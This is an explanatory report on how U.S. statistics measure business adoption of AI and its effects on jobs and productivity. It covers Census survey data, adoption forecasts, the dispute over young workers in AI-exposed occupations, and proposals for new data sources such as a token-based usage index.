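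Worker use was somewhat more widespread than use in business functions. Workers used AI for work tasks in 23 percent of firms, which employed 41 percent of all workers. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent reported that workers used it for writing or editing, and about half reported that they used it to search for information. Some firms reported worker use but no use in a business function, as when staff draft emails with a chatbot on their own initiative. Others reported the reverse, which could happen if a firm ran an automated forecasting system that no employee used directly.

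Haltiwanger had expected a bigger gap between the two kinds of use. He interprets the results as showing firms that know some of their workers use AI without being required to. But the 23 percent comes from whoever filled in the firm's form, so it leaves out any use that person did not know about. Measuring that hidden use would require asking both workers and employers at the same firms.

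## What the figures can say about AI's economic effects

Goldschlag thinks the BTOS question about expected use can predict fairly well how many firms will use AI in six months. He is far less confident about predicting what AI will do to jobs.

### Predicting use six months ahead

Goldschlag tests firms' expectations by comparing the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that did use it six months later. Under the production question, the two shares were close. The share expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until it sped up at the beginning of 2025.

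He then applied the method to the new any-function question. In November 2025, 17.3 percent of firms used AI, and their expectations implied a rise of about 4 points in six months, to roughly 21 percent by mid-May 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau reported 19.8 percent for the two weeks ending May 3, up 2.5 points with about two weeks left in the forecast period. By late June the rate was 21.7 percent, according to Kent Applied, so use reached the predicted level at most about six weeks late. The forecast did fairly well, given that the survey's rate can move by more than a point between rounds for no obvious reason.

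The next forecast was too low. Between December 2025 and May 2026, no more than about 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, but 24.6 percent were using it by early October, before the question's wording changed again.

A change in how fast AI use is growing is easier to predict than the level of use. If firms always overstated their future use by two points, every forecast of the level would be two points too high, but the forecasts would still show a change in growth six months early. The survey question causes errors of this kind. A firm that expects to use AI in the next six months, and does so once, has predicted correctly but may not count as a user in the two weeks when the Bureau checks. This pushes expectations above later measured use, while counting the many "don't know" answers as "no" pushes them down.

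Goldschlag's evidence on slopes comes from a single turning point, which he identified in hindsight. Growth in use slowed again in the second quarter of 2025, but he does not discuss whether expectations had flattened beforehand.

In a broader test, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis economists Highfill and Samuels have since found that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. According to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, expectations came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. A prediction of no change would have been wrong by about as much, because the national rate rose by only about 2 points every six months in the year before the rewording. Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms may be getting better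 at judging their own plans, but they want a longer series before drawing that conclusion.

Forecasts for single industries need more caution. In late 2025, Goldschlag read the figures to mean that AI use would rise by about 3 percentage points in both finance and professional services over six months. TechInformed reports that firms in both sectors underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026.

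### Fast compared with what?

Goldschlag argues that AI is spreading through businesses remarkably fast compared with past physical technologies, but is far from universal. Electricity supplied 9 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1909 and 53 percent in 1929, a gain of about 2.2 percentage points a year. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6 percent in 1984 to 49.8 percent in 1997, or about 1.9 points a year. Business use of AI rose by about 7 points between November 2025 and early October 2026.

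These figures measure horsepower, workers and firms, so the speeds are not strictly comparable, but computer use at work can at least be compared with AI use at work. Allen reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025, about five times the yearly gain for computers. That includes occasional users. The share using it every day rose by 2.9 points, which is much closer to the pace of computers, and people with a computer at work in the 1980s probably used it most days. AI also had a head start because it runs on computers that firms already own.

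Goldschlag accepts that social media also spread quickly, but he argues that a business adopting AI has more to do than a person opening an account, because it must work out where AI fits into its production.

### Why a use rate does not measure an effect

In May 2025, on *AI and Jobs*, an episode of EIG's podcast The New Bazaar, Goldschlag called AI's effect on labor markets "very highly uncertain", partly because new technologies create tasks and jobs that nobody foresaw. About 9 percent of firms used AI in production at the time. He also described research on AT&T's automation of telephone switchboards. Older operators lost wages and were less likely to work later, but the younger women who came after them found other jobs. A count of the exchanges that had installed the machines would not have shown either result.

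Goldschlag suggested watching use rates among firms and people, labor force participation and the mix of occupations. For policy, he favored measures that would be worthwhile whatever AI's effects turn out to be, such as expanding energy transmission. The interview is now a year and a half old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, but his June 2026 report contains no jobs forecast either.

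Use rates are weak evidence of AI's economic effects, partly because they don't measure how much people use it. Goldschlag cites the Real-Time Population Survey's finding that about 27 percent of workers used generative AI at work in a given week in late 2024, while the time it saved came to 1.4 percent of all work hours. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the most common answer among executives was that they used AI for an hour or less a week.

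Another reason is that productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. A factory that installs AI must first retrain staff, reorganize work and run new systems beside old ones, and it pays for all this before it gets the extra output. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence of this in manufacturing, using data for 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted AI built up unfinished inventory, bought robots and shed workers, while their productivity and profits fell in the short run, with larger losses at older plants.

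The same rate of AI use can raise or lower average productivity, depending on how many of the users are new, which is a problem for forecasters. In an invented example, 20 of 100 equal-sized firms use AI, and adopting it lowers a firm's productivity by 3 percent at first but eventually raises it by 6 percent. If 15 of the users are new and five are experienced, average productivity is 0.15 percent lower than it would be without AI. If five are new and 15 are experienced, it is 0.75 percent higher.

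It is unclear how far the J-curve applies to chatbots. The manufacturing study covers industrial systems that predate ChatGPT, and most firms now using AI report that they changed nothing about their business to use it. These firms may avoid the early losses but may also miss the later gains.

### What firms say about their own jobs

The Bureau's supplements ask AI-using firms directly how AI affected their total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, sets out both rounds:

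| Supplement | Employment increased | Employment decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023–February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025–February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Weighting firms by their number of workers gives much the same result, according to Tabarrok. This is good evidence against large, sudden job losses at firms using AI, but weaker evidence about slower changes. In the 2019 ABS, which covered three years, about 15 percent of AI-using firms reported that AI had increased their employment, and just under 10 percent reported that it had reduced it. The technology and the firms were different then, but six months may be too short for many effects to appear.

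The answers also do not show how many jobs were added or cut. A firm that cuts one job and a firm that cuts 500 both answer "decreased", so nearly equal shares of increases and decreases do not mean that job gains and losses balance out. A business that lost customers to a rival using AI would not be counted if it did not use AI itself.

Tabarrok finds signs that AI is replacing more work. Among firms where AI had taken over some employee tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent. But that group shrank from about a quarter of AI users to a tenth, perhaps partly because the Bureau asked the question differently. The share of all AI-using firms reporting a large number therefore barely changed, from about 0.6 to 0.7 percent. More firms use AI now, so more firms report that it has taken over a large number of tasks, but the typical AI-using firm does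 not seem to be replacing more tasks than before.

Bonney and colleagues (2026) compared firms statistically and found that using AI in business functions and investing to support it were both associated with falling employment. After accounting for those factors, they found no such association for workers' own use of AI. A small group of heavy users could account for this pattern, so it doesn't contradict the 95 percent figure. The pattern also doesn't prove that AI caused the declines, because a firm already planning to shrink might turn to AI to manage with fewer people.

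Goldschlag expects firms' own assessments of AI's effects to become less useful. The longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is to imagine the business without it. For example, a retailer that adopts AI forecasting may later redesign its warehouses and replace its software. If it then employs fewer people, its manager has to guess how much of the drop came from AI rather than the other changes.

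Expectations about AI's future effects are also hard to rely on. Yotzov and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of firms saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Firms' plans for AI have been a poor guide so far. Highfill and Samuels found no statistically significant fall in labor's contribution to output growth in industries where early adopters had wanted AI to automate labor.

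### The dispute over exposed young workers

Many studies of AI and jobs rely on AI exposure instead of data on AI use. Exposure is an estimate of how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Two accountants have the same exposure even if one uses AI all day and the other's employer bans it.

The best-known finding of this kind comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who combined exposure scores with records from the payroll company ADP. According to Goldschlag's summary, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs fell 16 percent relative to that of less exposed workers, after allowing for shocks to their firms. If employment rose by 5 percent in the less exposed jobs and fell by 12 percent in the exposed ones, for example, the relative fall would be about 16 percent.

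Goldschlag's study with Sarah Eckhardt, based on the CPS, found little evidence that employment outcomes differed by exposure to AI. But another study using the CPS linked exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Goldschlag and Eckhardt's result is also weak evidence against the ADP study because, as Goldschlag notes, the CPS has too few respondents for research on groups such as young programmers. A sharp fall in employment among a small group might not show up in an average for all exposed workers.

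Timing is a better objection, because two studies that Goldschlag cites, one using job postings and the other career profiles and unemployment claims, found that exposed jobs began to decline before ChatGPT appeared. A third found that policies on working from home predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did. Jobs that people can do on a computer at home are often jobs that AI can help with, so measures of exposure may reflect the effects of both remote work and AI. However, a study of firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI found that those firms reduced junior hiring. Such advertisements are closer to a measure of use than exposure is, though these firms may already have differed from others.

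In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effects on jobs and productivity as small so far. They think most of the transition is still to come.

Goldschlag concludes that public statistics cannot establish cause without further analysis. In early 2024, 29 percent of AI-using firms expected to add workers within six months, against 16 percent of other firms, but this may be because growing firms are more eager to try AI. Dinlersoz and colleagues found in earlier data that large firms were more likely to adopt AI, but that adopting it had not made them large. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity in their main model. When they changed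 their assumptions about when AI became widespread, the results became less robust and AI appeared to save labor.

### Goldschlag's eleven recommendations

Most of Goldschlag's recommendations would extend surveys and records that the government already has. Each fills a different gap:

| Gap | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed data on firms appear only every few years | AI questions in the ABS every year and regular BTOS supplements | Longer forms, and ABS results would still be late |
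| The main household survey does not cover AI use | AI questions in the CPS | Too few respondents to study narrow groups |
| Nobody counts hires and layoffs due to AI | AI questions in the monthly survey of job openings and turnover | Depends on firms' own judgment |
| The QWI do not show occupations | Add them from tax or state records | Privacy approvals and differences between states |
| The QWI appear about three quarters late | Add the National Directory of New Hires | Combining sensitive records |
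| Job records do not show which firms use AI | Link them to ABS and BTOS answers | Covers only firms that answered |
| Surveys reveal little about how much firms use AI | Agreements for AI companies to share data | Confidentiality and matching customers to firms |
| AI companies classify usage in different ways | A standard method | Companies must agree on it |
| AI startups are hard to track | A public series based on business applications | Hard to tell AI users from AI makers |
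| Data on new graduates are thin or slow | Link more university records to the QWI | Agreements with individual institutions |
| Published tables cannot establish cause | More support for research on confidential records | Money and restricted access |

Linking survey answers to job records looks the most valuable for the effort involved, because it requires nothing more from businesses. Researchers could find the employees of firms that reported using AI in unemployment insurance records, then compare hiring and departures before and after adoption with those at similar firms that did not use AI. If the records also included occupations, researchers could see whether a firm using AI had stopped hiring junior programmers in particular. They would still have to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI.

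Adding occupations is harder. One way is to extract them from income tax returns, where people describe their jobs in their own words. The other is to have employers report them to the state, as Washington State already requires, but every state would need to do this in a compatible way. A group of senators has suggested collecting occupations through the survey of job openings instead. Goldschlag prefers the QWI because they draw on millions of records and could give far more detail without burdening employers.

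New survey questions are quicker to introduce, but they would make the BTOS longer, which could lower its already low response rate. Counts of layoffs due to AI would fill a gap in the data, but they would depend on the same self-assessment that Goldschlag expects to become less reliable, so the case for collecting them is strongest now.

The Bureau plans to move questions on generative AI and employment into the core of the BTOS, which would meet part of his first recommendation. Its August household survey covered some of what he wants from the CPS.

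### An index of AI usage

Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the ADP study, put more weight on data from AI companies. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, they propose a Generative AI Intensity Index, building on an idea from the policy group SeedAI. AI companies already count the tokens (small units of text, such as words or parts of words) that their models process. The index would convert this usage into a common unit, add it up by industry and region, and combine it with surveys. The AI companies would remove identifying details before sharing their totals, and businesses would not have to fill in extra forms.

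A token index would measure the intensity of AI use almost in real time, which the BTOS cannot do. But tokens are a poor measure of economic value. A program that writes and tests software may use millions of them, while a short answer that changes an investment decision may use a few hundred. Software work could therefore dominate the index. A more efficient model might also do the same job with fewer tokens, so the index could fall while the work done with AI stayed the same.

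Goldschlag also notes that AI companies probably do not know enough about their customers to assign usage to industries, especially when one customer has offices or factories in several. He proposes that they share customer information with statistical agencies, which could match it to the agencies' business records under strict confidentiality rules. This would require more trust from AI companies and their customers. The Census Bureau once considered using the ABS to ask AI producers about their customers, but decided this was not feasible because of problems with measurement, processing and confidentiality.

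The choice between the two designs depends on what the data are for. Industry totals would be enough to show where AI use is growing, and they pose less risk to privacy. Makridis and Brynjolfsson also want the index to give early warning of changes in demand for workers, such as lawyers or graphic designers. Totals are less suited to that, because usage in a law firm would rise whether AI was helping its junior lawyers or replacing them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow employment at the firms using AI, which Goldschlag's matched records would allow.
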